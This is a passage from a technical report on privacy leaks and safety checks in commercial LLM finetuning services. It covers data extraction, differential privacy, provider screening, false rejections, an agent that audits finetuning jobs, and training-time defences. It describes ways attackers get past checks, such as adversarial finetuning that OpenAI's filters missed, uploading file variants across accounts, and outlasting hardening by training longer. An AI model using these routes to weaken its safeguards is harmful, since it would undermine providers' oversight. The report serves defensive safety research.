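In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between one and 50 times, in a finetuning set of 75,000 other examples. They trained adapters on four models with 1 to 2 billion weights for three epochs, then prompted each model with the text that preceded each secret. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 16.4% of the secrets that appeared five times, 64.4% of those that appeared ten times and 94.7% of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma 3 1B reproduced almost none of the secrets that appeared ten times and 61.7% of those that appeared 50 times.

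The groups contained different secrets, so Noor and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 2B on the same 50 secrets, varying the number of copies. The model output none of them after one copy, 36% after five and 90% after ten. This is strong evidence that repetition itself causes the leak. These rates may be higher than most customers would see, though, because one of the training tasks was to find personal details in a text and write them out.

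Szep and colleagues tested a situation closer to a hospital's by training Llama 3.2 1B to write follow-up plans from real German discharge summaries. Patients' names appeared in the prompts but not in the desired answers. Given the preceding text and the first letter of a name, the model completed the name 25 times before finetuning and 91 times after. Both totals covered only 15 different names, and the number varied widely between training runs. For models with 8 to 12 billion weights, finetuning did not consistently increase the number of names they could extract.

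In those summaries, a name's frequency explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. This seems to contradict Noor and colleagues, but they repeated whole passages, while a name in hospital records appears in many different contexts. Szep and colleagues also found that the model memorised names in document headers, which were among the most frequent, only at a much higher learning rate. Counting how often each name occurs would therefore give a provider a poor estimate of the risk, and searching for repeated passages should be more useful.

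Adapters generally leak less than full finetuning. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tests an easier attack, which only predicts whether a given text was in the training data. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of other texts, the attack identified 99.0% of the training texts of a fully finetuned Llama 2 7B, but 17.6% when only an adapter was trained. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that adapters cut memorisation by up to a factor of ten with hardly any loss of accuracy, and *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found them highly resistant to extraction.

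*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) found the opposite. After 20 epochs, an adapter had memorised personal data about as much as a fully finetuned model did. The length of training may explain much of the disagreement, since a 20-epoch job trains the model 20 times on a record that appears only once in the file. A customer who trains for a few epochs on a file without duplicates is probably at much lower risk.

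### Differentially private training

Differentially private training limits how much any one example can change the model. Ordinary training combines the gradients of a batch of examples into one update. The private version calculates each example's gradient separately and shrinks, or "clips", any that exceed a set length. It then sums the gradients, adds enough random noise to hide the effect of any one of them, and uses the result to update the weights.

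Let $M$ be the training procedure, $D$ and $D'$ two datasets that differ in one example, and $S$ any set of possible finished models. The guarantee is

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less difference the example makes. $\delta$ is a small allowance, often 0.00001. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 148, so an outcome with a 0.1% chance without the example could have a chance of up to 15% with it. The guarantee applies to single examples rather than people. If a patient appears in $k$ examples, $\varepsilon$ grows to $k\varepsilon$ for that patient. With 50 examples it is 250, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

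In practice, the protection can be much stronger than the formula guarantees. At $\varepsilon = 5$, Noor and colleagues extracted none of the secrets in 9,600 attempts, including 960 attempts on secrets that appeared 50 times. A more persistent attacker might still succeed. Clipping without noise was unreliable. When secrets appeared 50 times, Gemma 3 1B leaked 83.3% of them with clipping and 61.7% without clipping.

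The loss of accuracy is often severe. The table gives task scores out of 100. These are accuracy scores, except that pathology reports are scored by F1 and follow-up plans by how similar in meaning they are to a reference text.

| Study | Model and task | $\varepsilon$ | Ordinary training | Private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, news topics | 5 | 89.9 | 77.8 |
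| Noor and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, whether one sentence follows from another | 5 | 78.8 | 47.4 |
| Noor and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, whether one sentence follows from another | 5 | 86.5 | 73.8 |
| Szep and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, types of financial document | 6 | 87.2 | 74.8 |
| Szep and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, data from pathology reports | 6 | 86.2 | 55.1 |
| Szep and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, follow-up plans | 6 | 71.9 | 70.1 |

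Noor and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs for private and non-private training. Szep and colleagues found that private training often needs larger batches, higher learning rates and more time, so better settings might recover some of the lost accuracy. Those settings might also bring back some of the leakage, because a model that has learned little about the task has probably memorised little too. Even so, most customers in the table would lose 12 points or more, and a loss of two points can be enough to make finetuning not worth the money.

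Private training also uses more memory. At four bytes per weight, one example's gradient for an adapter with 40 million weights takes 160 MB, so holding the gradients for a batch of 64 at once takes about 10 GB. Training all the weights of an 8-billion-weight model would take 2 TB for the same batch. A provider can save memory by processing a few examples at a time, but the GPU then runs less efficiently.

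Preference training may offer a better trade-off between privacy and task performance for larger models. Szep and colleagues used DPO to teach finetuned models to prefer text with the names masked. For Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the number of names completed from a first letter from 48 to 3, while with private training the number was 50. The task score fell from 73.9 to 70.1. These results come from a single run, and the method gives no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

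For most customers, cleaning the training file first is cheaper than any of these methods. AWS warns that a finetuned model can reproduce its training data and tells customers to filter out confidential text before training. Removing duplicate passages should also help, since the models revealed little of the text that appeared only once in their training data. Neither step fully protects a hospital whose summaries must mention the same patient's rare condition in several different letters.

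### When confidentiality gets in the way of safety checks

Providers usually check files automatically, as a compromise between having staff read every file and having them read none. Microsoft screens training data by category of harm without showing it to staff. But a program may flag a hospital's psychiatric notes, which a person would recognise as ordinary clinical work. Microsoft similarly acknowledges that when it monitors requests, detection "may be less accurate" without human review. So when staff read less, a provider may miss more abuse and also wrongly reject more legitimate work.

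Keeping data only briefly makes later investigation harder. Suppose a finetuned model passes its safety test in March, and in September the provider discovers a kind of attack that the test could not detect. If the provider stored only the verdict "deployable", it has no test answers to search for signs of the attack. It can run a new test if the model still exists, but the customer may have deleted both the model and the training file. Customer-held encryption keys create the same problem. Fireworks, for example, lets a customer revoke its key at any time, after which Fireworks can no longer decrypt the stored data.

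Keeping customers' data separate can hide abuse that is spread across accounts. An attacker could open five accounts and upload slightly different versions of a harmful file until one passes. A reviewer who sees only one account would find a few failed jobs, which many honest customers also have. Comparing jobs across accounts would reveal the repetition, but the provider would have to keep something from each file and use one customer's data to judge another's. The earlier version of AWS's policy describes a milder approach, in which AWS looks for recurring behaviour in its classifiers' scores and doesn't store the text. Scores reveal much less about a customer than its files do, but the provider can't later search them for something the classifiers didn't measure.

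The argument for more inspection is that attacks cost little, so an attacker can make many attempts. If the provider keeps no record of them, earlier attempts don't count against the attacker. Inspection can also help honest customers, because a human reviewer can overturn a mistaken rejection.

But most of the customers whose data staff would read have done nothing wrong. Suppose 100 of 100,000 jobs are harmful, and a check catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Staff who read every flagged file would open 999 innocent customers' files to find 90 harmful ones. A thief could also steal any stored copy, or a court could demand it, and some hospitals and law firms may not be allowed to use a service whose staff can read their records. Inspection is also less useful for open-weight models, because an attacker who expects it can train the same model on rented hardware.

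The case for inspection is therefore strongest for powerful models that an attacker cannot get elsewhere. AWS's rules for requests roughly follow this pattern, with compulsory retention for the Claude Fable models and none for many others. Some large companies are exempt until the end of 2026. After that, AWS plans to let them keep the retained traffic in their own storage under their own keys, where automatic checks can still examine it. The provider would then hold fewer copies, but the retained traffic would help investigators only if the customer could not delete it or revoke the key within the 30 days.

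## Checking the training data and the finished model

Before a finetuned model reaches end users, a provider can check the customer's training data and test the model itself. The provider needs to do both, because each can miss harm that the other would catch. A check of the data alone would have passed the ten unflagged examples that Qi and colleagues used on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A test of the finished model covers a limited set of prompts, so it may miss dangerous advice on one narrow subject, even if the training file is full of it.

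### Microsoft's two checks

Microsoft runs both checks automatically within the job. Before training starts, it scores the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. Its general content filters grade these harms as safe, low, medium or high, and the data check presumably uses a similar scale. If the data contains harm above a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories of harm it found and asks them to fix the data and try again.

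After training, Microsoft simulates a conversation with the finished model and scores the answers in the same four categories. Microsoft offers a similar test for whole applications, in which one GPT-4o model writes adversarial prompts and another labels the answers from very low to high risk and gives reasons. The test of finetuned models uses Azure's built-in risk metrics, so it probably works in much the same way. If a model gives $k_c$ harmful answers to $n_c$ prompts in category $c$, Microsoft in effect blocks its deployment when

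$$\frac{k_c}{n_c} > \tau_c \quad \text{for any category } c$$

Microsoft sets each threshold $\tau_c$ and does not disclose its value. Customers cannot change the thresholds, even if they have customised the content filters on their deployed models.

A customer whose job fails either check pays nothing for the training. If the finished model fails, Microsoft bears the cost of training it, so it has a good reason to catch as much as possible in the data first. The policy is fair to honest customers, but it also means that dishonest ones aren't charged for failed attempts.

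None of the four categories obviously covers malware or fraud. The code for working ransomware, for example, is neither violent nor hateful as text. In Qi and colleagues' tests, malware and fraud were two of the subjects on which ordinary finetuning weakened refusals most.

Microsoft wrote this description for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Its more recent guide, *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, also covers GPT-4.1, o4-mini and, in a private preview, GPT-5. Microsoft says there that pausing a job produces a deployable checkpoint only after safety evaluations, so it still tests newer models. The guide doesn't list the categories or thresholds, so Microsoft may have changed them. Pausing works only for OpenAI's models, so it is unclear whether a finetuned Llama or Qwen model has to pass the same test.

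### OpenAI's checks

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories, which cover more than Microsoft's four. They also include illicit acts and praise or assistance for ideologies that OpenAI's policies prohibit. OpenAI divides some subjects more finely, separating instructions for self-harm from statements that someone intends to harm themselves, and sexual content involving minors from sexual content in general.

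Customers learn which categories failed, but some categories are vaguely defined. OpenAI defines "advice" as advice or guidance that violates its policies, and "sensitive" as sensitive data that violates them. A tax adviser whose model fails on "advice" would still have to guess which answers caused the failure.

OpenAI also screens training files. When it refuses one, its standard message is that the file either contains "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or attempts to create outputs that violate them. A customer quotes this message in the OpenAI forum thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*. The wording suggests that OpenAI tolerates a few bad examples, and that it can refuse a file for what its examples would together teach the model.

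Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* that checks which judge training examples or requests one at a time cannot stop all misuse of a finetuning service. Providers therefore need to look at examples together.

### An agent that audits finetuning jobs

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built a check that considers the whole finetuning job. Their auditor is an agent, a language model that can use software tools and choose its own next step. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 without further training and told it to investigate a job, then give a risk score from 0 to 10 with evidence.

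The agent has access to the training file, the finetuned model and the base model. It can read single training examples or request a summary of the whole file. Other copies of a language model write this summary in sections and combine them. The agent can also send the same prompt to both models and compare the answers to see what the job changed. It can run the 330 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues as a benchmark, adapt that benchmark to what it found in the training file, and write short programs. An audit usually takes about 20 steps. The provider then chooses a threshold and treats any job that scores at or above it as adversarial.

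Egler and colleagues tested the auditor on 13 models they had finetuned through OpenAI's service. Eight came from attacks that other researchers had published, and OpenAI's checks had stopped none of them. They trained the other five on benign data: two general sets of assistant answers, a set on proteins and disease, a set in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. For each combination of tools, they audited every model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of the adversarial models and 100 of the benign ones.

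With all the tools and a threshold of 9, the auditor caught the adversarial models in 56.2% of audits and wrongly flagged the benign ones in 1%. It caught each of the eight attacks at least once. The table gives its detection rate for adversarial models at three false-alarm rates.

| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
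| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions and summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Training data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The standard benchmark sends every model the same harmful requests, which is roughly what a provider's general test does. On its own, it succeeded in fewer than one in five adversarial audits at a 1% false-alarm rate. Reading the training data worked slightly better. The detection rate more than doubled when the agent could use what it had read to design its own test. Microsoft and OpenAI do not describe using their data checks to design their model tests.

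The 56.2% detection rate depends on allowing one false alarm in 100 benign audits, a rate of 1%. When Egler and colleagues allowed none, detection with all the tools fell to 6.2%, so a single benign audit with a very high score accounts for most of the difference. Even if the audits were independent, one false alarm in 100 would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate from almost zero to about 5%. The audits covered only five benign models, so they weren't independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

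Giving the agent more tools did not always help. When it had only the training data, there was an 85% chance that a randomly chosen adversarial audit would score higher than a randomly chosen benign one (counting ties as half). When it had all the tools, the chance was 81%, because it also found more problems in benign models.

Combining audits seems more promising. Egler and colleagues gave another agent the reports from ten separate audits and let it investigate further before giving a single score. When the agents had access only to the training data and the two models, this raised detection from 5.6% to 49.4% with no false alarms, but it takes more than ten times as much work per job. Detection also depends on which language model runs the audit. With the same limited tools and a 1% false-alarm rate, OpenAI's o3 caught the attack in 16.6% of audits of adversarial jobs, and Claude Sonnet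 4 in 20.3%. Both models date from 2025, and a current one might do better.

The auditor struggles most with benign data that makes a model slightly less safe. It often gave such jobs high scores, sometimes with good reason. The model trained on Kashmiri occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful or coherent. One of the general datasets, Alpaca, raised harmfulness scores in several earlier experiments. Someone could also misuse a model that writes insecure code for teaching.

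Whether these are false alarms depends on what the provider wants to find. If it is looking for malicious customers, the alarm about the Kashmiri data is false, because that customer is innocent. The alarm may be right if the goal is to find unsafe models, but then the provider should help the customer repair the model instead of treating the job as an attack. A single score cannot distinguish a malicious customer from an innocent one whose model has become unsafe. Even a harmful answer is weak evidence, because a skilled auditor can sometimes get one from a model that finetuning has not damaged.

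Egler and colleagues do not consider the auditor ready for production because attackers would still often get past it. They also want it to be cheaper and to raise fewer false alarms.

### False rejections when attacks are rare

A false rejection happens when a safety check blocks a legitimate dataset, job or finetuned model. Even a low rate of false rejections can add up to many, because almost all customers are legitimate.

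In the earlier example of 100,000 jobs, a check catches 90 of the 100 malicious jobs and wrongly flags 999 honest ones, or 1% of the honest jobs. Only about 8% of its flags are right. If the provider blocks every flagged job, it turns away about 11 honest customers for each attacker it stops.

In general, let $\pi$ be the share of jobs that are malicious, $d$ the share of those that the check catches, and $f$ the share of legitimate jobs that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is

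$$P = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the same check would wrongly flag about 10 jobs instead of 999, and 90% of its flags would be correct. Catching more attackers would help much less. If the check caught all 100 malicious jobs but still had a 1% false-alarm rate, only 9% of its flags would be correct.

| Malicious jobs in 100,000 | Share caught | False-alarm rate | Malicious jobs flagged | Legitimate jobs flagged | Flags that are right |
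|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 56.2% | 1% | 56 | 999 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |

The third row uses the auditor's results when it had all its tools. The last row shows how much the accuracy of the flags depends on the share of malicious jobs, which is an assumption in all these examples. A provider that mostly serves large companies under contract might see far fewer than one malicious job in 1,000, and then nearly every flag would be wrong.

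Even confirming that a check has a false-alarm rate of 0.01% is hard. If a check raises no false alarms on $n$ legitimate jobs, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would therefore take about 30,000 legitimate jobs, compared with the five benign models in the auditor's test. Only a large provider has that many jobs, and it can use them only if it still has the files and its customers allow it.

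False alarms accumulate when a job has to pass several checks. If the data check and the model test each independently block 1% of legitimate jobs, about 2% of legitimate jobs fail at least one. Similarly, if a test has separate thresholds for 13 categories, each with a 0.1% chance of wrongly blocking a model, the whole test could wrongly block 1.3% of legitimate models.

An unchanged model can pass a safety test once and fail it the next time by chance, especially if its true rate of harmful answers is close to the threshold. Suppose a test sends 100 prompts in one category and blocks any model that gives more than five harmful answers. A model that answers harmfully 4% of the time should pass, but it will fail about 21% of the time. A model with a true rate of 7% should fail, but it will pass about 29% of the time. A longer test would reduce both errors but cost more.

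A company that trains on recipes will probably never have a job falsely rejected. The risk is concentrated among content moderators, hospitals, security firms and others whose legitimate data looks harmful. If these customers submit 2% of the legitimate jobs and receive all the false rejections, an average false rejection rate of 1% means the provider rejects half of their legitimate jobs.

### What customers report

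Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft gives a false-rejection rate in its descriptions of these checks. Customers complain about rejections on OpenAI's developer forum and Microsoft's question-and-answer site, but the rate cannot be estimated from these complaints, because people whose jobs pass have little reason to post and a customer may be wrong about what its own file contains. The complaints are still useful as examples of some ways the checks can fail.

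Many complaints involve OpenAI's public moderation tool, which scores any text for harm. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, the customer ran every training example through the tool. It flagged hardly any, but OpenAI refused the file. In *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, one customer deleted every example flagged in any category, and OpenAI still refused the remaining 6% of the data. Another deleted 17 of 900 examples, and OpenAI refused that file too.

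Cohen (2024) describes a similar experience with Microsoft in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*. He cleaned his data with OpenAI's moderation tool, but Microsoft still rejected it for violence, without identifying the rows responsible. Some of his examples came from films and television programmes.

Such mismatches may be correct, because a check that considers examples together should sometimes refuse a file whose examples all pass individually. The findings of Davies and colleagues are a good reason to have such a check. But customers naturally treat the public tool as a preview of the finetuning check, and because nobody has told them it isn't one, they may spend days deleting useful examples.

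Other customers report that OpenAI's checks gave different results for the same data. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer was training GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analyses. A dataset that had passed earlier produced a model that failed OpenAI's test, even though the random seed and settings were the same. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update "to prevent this from happening again", which suggests that the fault was in the test. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a customer ran two almost identical jobs at the same time, and OpenAI completed one and blocked the other.

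*Fine-tuning blocked* describes a dataset that OpenAI accepted for GPT-3.5 but rejected for GPT-4.1 mini and several other newer models. This may have been deliberate, since a more capable model can do more damage and may warrant a stricter check. The customer had no way to know whether OpenAI had applied a stricter rule or made a mistake.

Even a provider's representatives may not know what has changed. In *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA* (2025), a Microsoft customer asked whether the threshold for detecting CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to block bots) had changed that month. A moderator for Microsoft answered that OpenAI had "likely" made the detection stricter.

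Sometimes an error in the safety test causes a finetuning job to fail. On 12 February 2026, a customer described a 47-minute training run in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. Training succeeded and OpenAI's system created the model, but the safety test had an internal error. After three attempts over more than 40 minutes, OpenAI's system marked the job as failed. Other customers reported the same error with completely different datasets.

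The problem returned on 12 May, when a customer reported three failures on two other models in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, a post on OpenAI's forum. The customer said OpenAI had never officially explained the February errors. In a related thread, *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, someone asked for a release note about a fix, and the person who had announced the fix replied that he had nothing more to share.

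A failed job can harm the customer even when the provider doesn't charge for it. The customer in *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?* had a $500 job flagged for harassment, although the data taught the model a specialised programming language. OpenAI's automated support said the company had never taken the money because the job had failed. The customer then spent a week trying to train again, but the jobs got stuck at the file-validation stage. A company that has promised its clients a new model by a certain date may lose far more from such a delay than the price of the training.

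The remaining complaints are about rejections that customers had no way to resolve. In *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal*, OpenAI refused a dataset for a personal therapy assistant, although ChatGPT had answered the same prompts well. The customer could not find the cause or a way to appeal. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described a company that already had Microsoft's permission to modify its content filters. The company needed violent examples to train a classifier, but the permission did not extend to Microsoft's data check, which rejected the file because of those examples.

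### Stable versions and clear results

A customer that retrains its model every month needs to know whether a new rejection comes from its data or from a change in the check. A provider can show this by recording the check's version number with every result and announcing new versions. Before it switches versions, it can run the new check on jobs that the old one accepted and count how many it rejects. If the new version rejects 3% of jobs that have caused no trouble in use, the provider should find out why before release.

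A provider can't always give notice before changing a check, because if it discovers that attackers are getting past one, it has to fix it at once. It can still tell affected customers that the rule has changed, so that they don't search their files for an error that isn't there.

The provider should also distinguish a failed test from one that did not run because of an internal error. After an internal error, the provider should keep the model blocked, since nobody knows whether it is safe, but it can save the trained model and repeat only the test. Marking the entire job as failed makes the customer train again and misleads the customer's engineers into thinking the data was at fault.

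### Reasons that a customer can act on

A list of failed categories may be enough for a customer with 50 examples, who can reread them all in an hour, but it is of little use to a customer with 50,000. Microsoft's error messages seem to have improved. Cohen's in 2024 had no line numbers, while Ayala's in 2025 gave a count of 70 for violence and had a heading for sample lines.

It also helps to count the rejected files by cause. Hassan K (2025) reported that Microsoft had rejected about a third of a set of engineering images. The message listed 889 files that were not valid images, 131 that contained CAPTCHAs, 35 that were too large, six with faces and one with people. More than four-fifths of the rejections were therefore about file format rather than safety. Hassan K disagreed with the findings, since the files opened normally, but knew what to dispute.

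Some reasons for rejection are almost impossible to guess. SkillsMP's *azure-ai-fine-tuning*, a third-party copy of a guide to Microsoft's service, warns that Microsoft's moderation may reject reinforcement finetuning prompts that ask a model to show its reasoning step by step, because it may treat them as an attempt to extract the model's hidden reasoning. A customer told that its file of school mathematics problems was unsafe would not think of this. The same guide includes a script that scores every row from 0 to 7 for each of Microsoft's four kinds of harm and can save a file with only the rows that pass.

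Reasons can also make it clear that two checks conflict. The obvious remedy for a model that fails OpenAI's safety test is to add examples in which it refuses harmful requests. But a commenter in the February thread warned that OpenAI's data check may reject the file because those examples contain the harmful requests. A data check should therefore judge the prompt and the desired answer together, because a request for help with a crime is safe training data when it is followed by a refusal.

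Detailed reasons can also help attackers. The provider can reduce this risk by naming the lines that caused the problem without giving their scores or the threshold. An honest customer mostly needs to know which lines to look at. The provider should keep the prompts in the model test secret, because the test doesn't measure much if people know them in advance.

### Appeals and staged review

When only 8% of flags are right, most customers who appeal will have been blocked wrongly. In the 100,000-job example, 999 of the 1,089 blocked customers are legitimate. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes per case, reviewing all 1,089 takes about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of one person's work. A large provider could staff that, and there would be fewer cases if some customers did not appeal.

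A human reviewer can consider evidence that a classifier isn't given, such as who the customer is and what the product does. A hospital could explain why its notes mention overdoses, and agree to let the reviewer open only the flagged lines. OpenAI has used some review of this kind. In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, someone replying on OpenAI's behalf mentioned a "trust tier" in which the company reviews the use cases of large and small partners, and said that customers cannot join just by paying. The same person wished for "better precision" in deciding which datasets were harmful.

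Appeals come after the customer has lost time. With staged review, the provider investigates a flagged job before rejecting it. A fast check screens every job, and only the jobs it flags go on to a slower, more accurate check. Suppose the fast check flags 90 malicious and 999 legitimate jobs, as before, and the slower check again catches 90% of the malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. The slower check would then flag 81 malicious jobs and about 10 legitimate ones, so 89% of the final rejections would be correct. The provider would run the slower check 1,089 times instead of 100,000.

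The second check would, however, clear nine malicious jobs that the first had caught. The calculation also assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, which is optimistic. Any check that reads the text could wrongly flag a hospital's psychiatric notes, so a second check of the same text would probably repeat many of the first one's errors. The stages should use different evidence, for example the training file first, then the finished model's behaviour, then the customer's explanation.

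The auditor that Egler and colleagues built would fit in the middle of such a process. Running it only on flagged jobs would make it much more affordable, and its report would give a human reviewer specific examples to check. It should not clear flagged jobs by itself, because it missed adversarial models in 44% of audits at the threshold that gave the best-known result. Its false-alarm rate might also be well above 1% here, since the legitimate jobs it audits would already look suspicious.

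Staged review doesn't catch the ten malicious jobs that the initial check missed. They are among almost 99,000 other unflagged jobs, so an audit of 1,000 chosen at random would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. A provider is more likely to discover these models from how people use them after deployment.

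## Training methods that keep the model safe

Checks can only accept or reject a finetuning job. A provider can also change the training itself so that a file containing harmful examples still produces a model that refuses dangerous requests. An honest customer with a few harmful examples in its data would then get a usable model instead of a rejected job.

### Four conditions for a defence

In 2024, Rosati and colleagues set four conditions for a defence against harmful finetuning. Resistance means harmful training never makes the model harmful, or does so only after many training steps. Stability means the defended model does harmless tasks as well as before. Generalisation means the defence also works against harmful examples the defender didn't have when building it. Trainability means harmless finetuning improves the model about as quickly as it would without the defence.

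In hosted finetuning, a defence is useless unless it meets the trainability condition. It could meet the other three by making the model almost impossible to change, and the customer would then pay for a job that teaches the model nothing. Stability also helps the customer, but only indirectly, by preserving the general abilities that the finetuned model builds on. Rosati and colleagues made trainability optional because requiring it might rule out promising methods, but they were thinking mainly of models whose weights anyone can download.

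A provider can test trainability by comparing customer accuracy after a defended job with accuracy after plain SFT on the same data. Plain SFT is too weak a baseline for testing resistance, because on harmful data it produces a very harmful model, and almost any defence looks good beside it. Rosati and colleagues' stricter standard requires the finetuned model to be no more harmful than the safety-trained model was before the job.

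### Hardening the base model before any job

Some defences change the base model's safety training, before customers use the model. Vaccine (2024) disturbs the model's internal representations during this training, so that the model learns to refuse even when they are disturbed. Booster (2025) adds a penalty based on how much one training step on harmful examples would lower the model's loss on them. A model with a low penalty learns slowly from such examples.

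Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, extend Booster's idea. Their safety training minimises

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda_t\,L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) + \lambda_r\,L_{\text{refusal}}(\theta')$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $L_{\text{align}}$ is the SFT loss on harmful prompts paired with refusals.
- $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the SFT loss on the same prompts paired with answers that comply.
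- $\theta' = \theta - \rho\,\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)/\lVert\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\rVert$ is a copy of the model after one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that teaches it harmful answers fastest. Here $\nabla$ denotes the gradient.
- $L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta)$ is how far the harmful loss can fall within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights. In practice, Nguyen and colleagues estimate it as $L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - L_{\text{harm}}(\theta')$.
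- $L_{\text{refusal}}(\theta')$ is the loss of the slightly damaged copy on harmful prompts paired with generic refusals, such as "I cannot fulfill your request".
- $\lambda_r$ is a fixed weight, set to 0.05, and $\lambda_t$ is a weight that the training program recalculates at every step.

Suppose the model's loss on harmful answers is 5.0 and one small harmful step would reduce it to 4.2, so the sharpness is 0.8. If safety training changes the weights so that the same step reduces the loss only to 4.9, the sharpness is 0.1, and a few harmful examples in a customer's file will have much less effect.

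The rule for $\lambda_t$ is

$$\lambda_t = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{a_t - \nabla L_{\text{sharp}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{align}}}{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{sharp}}\rVert^2}\right\}$$

where $a_t$ is the smallest acceptable progress on sharpness at step $t$. If ordinary safety training already reduces the sharpness enough, $\lambda_t$ is zero. Otherwise it is just large enough to make up the difference. With a constant $\lambda_t$, this part of the method would be the same as Booster.

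Hardening is attractive for a large provider because it only has to be done once per base model. On Llama 2 7B, it took Nguyen and colleagues 5.81 hours on one GPU, compared with 1.00 hour for ordinary safety training. But reducing sharpness was not enough on its own. After finetuning on school mathematics problems with 20% harmful data, the harmful score fell from 23.9% to 13.0%. Hardening slows harmful learning, but a customer can still get past it by training for longer or with a higher learning rate.

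Models hardened with Vaccine averaged a harmful score of 40.9% across four tasks after finetuning, worse than the 33.6% average for models with ordinary safety training.

### Mixing in safety data and weighting examples

The provider controls the training program during the job, so it can change what the model learns from the customer's file. The simplest approach is to also train on some of the provider's refusal examples. Lisa (2024) alternates between the customer's data and safety data, with a penalty that keeps the weights from moving far between switches. In the mathematics test by Nguyen and colleagues, Lisa cut the harmful score from 23.9% to 5.9% but lowered accuracy from 10.9% to 9.2%.

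A provider can instead give suspicious examples less influence. SEAL (2025) trains a separate program to rank the examples in each customer's file, then keeps only a fixed share of them. Keeping 80% discards many good examples if only 1% are harmful, and lets some harmful ones through if 30% are. The Bayesian Data Scheduler (2025) uses the data to estimate how likely each example is to be safe and adjusts that example's influence during training, without needing simulated attacks.

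The job-time half of Antibody also adjusts examples as training proceeds. For a prompt $x_i$ with the customer's answer $y_i$, it calculates a score and then a weight:

$$r_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_r$ is a generic refusal, $B$ is the number of examples in the batch, and $\tau$ controls how much the weights differ. Nguyen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1. The training program multiplies each example's gradient by its weight.

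In a batch of four examples with scores of 2, 2, 1 and −3, the weights are 42%, 42%, 15% and 0.3%. If the last example is a request for a bomb recipe followed by a full answer, the model learns almost nothing from it, whereas plain SFT would give it a weight of 25%.

The last example could also be a security company's phishing email for staff training. A safety-trained model is more likely to refuse than to write that email, so the example gets almost no weight and the model doesn't learn the customer's task. This false rejection of a single example is harder to notice than a rejected file, because the job still succeeds and the customer sees no error.

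The weights may also slow learning on ordinary tasks, because the customer's hardest examples are often the ones with answers to which the model assigns the lowest probability. In the mathematics test, adding the weights to the hardened model cut the harmful score from 13.0% to 4.4% but reduced accuracy from 16.0% to 13.8%. When Nguyen and colleagues also added the refusal term to the earlier safety training, the harmful score fell to 1.2% and accuracy rose to 15.1%.

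### Projecting the gradient

Another approach leaves the customer's examples alone and removes the part of each update that would weaken refusals. It uses the gradients of the customer's loss and the safety loss, $g_{\text{task}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$, whose dot product is negative when they conflict. In that case, gradient projection replaces the task gradient with

$$g' = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}$$

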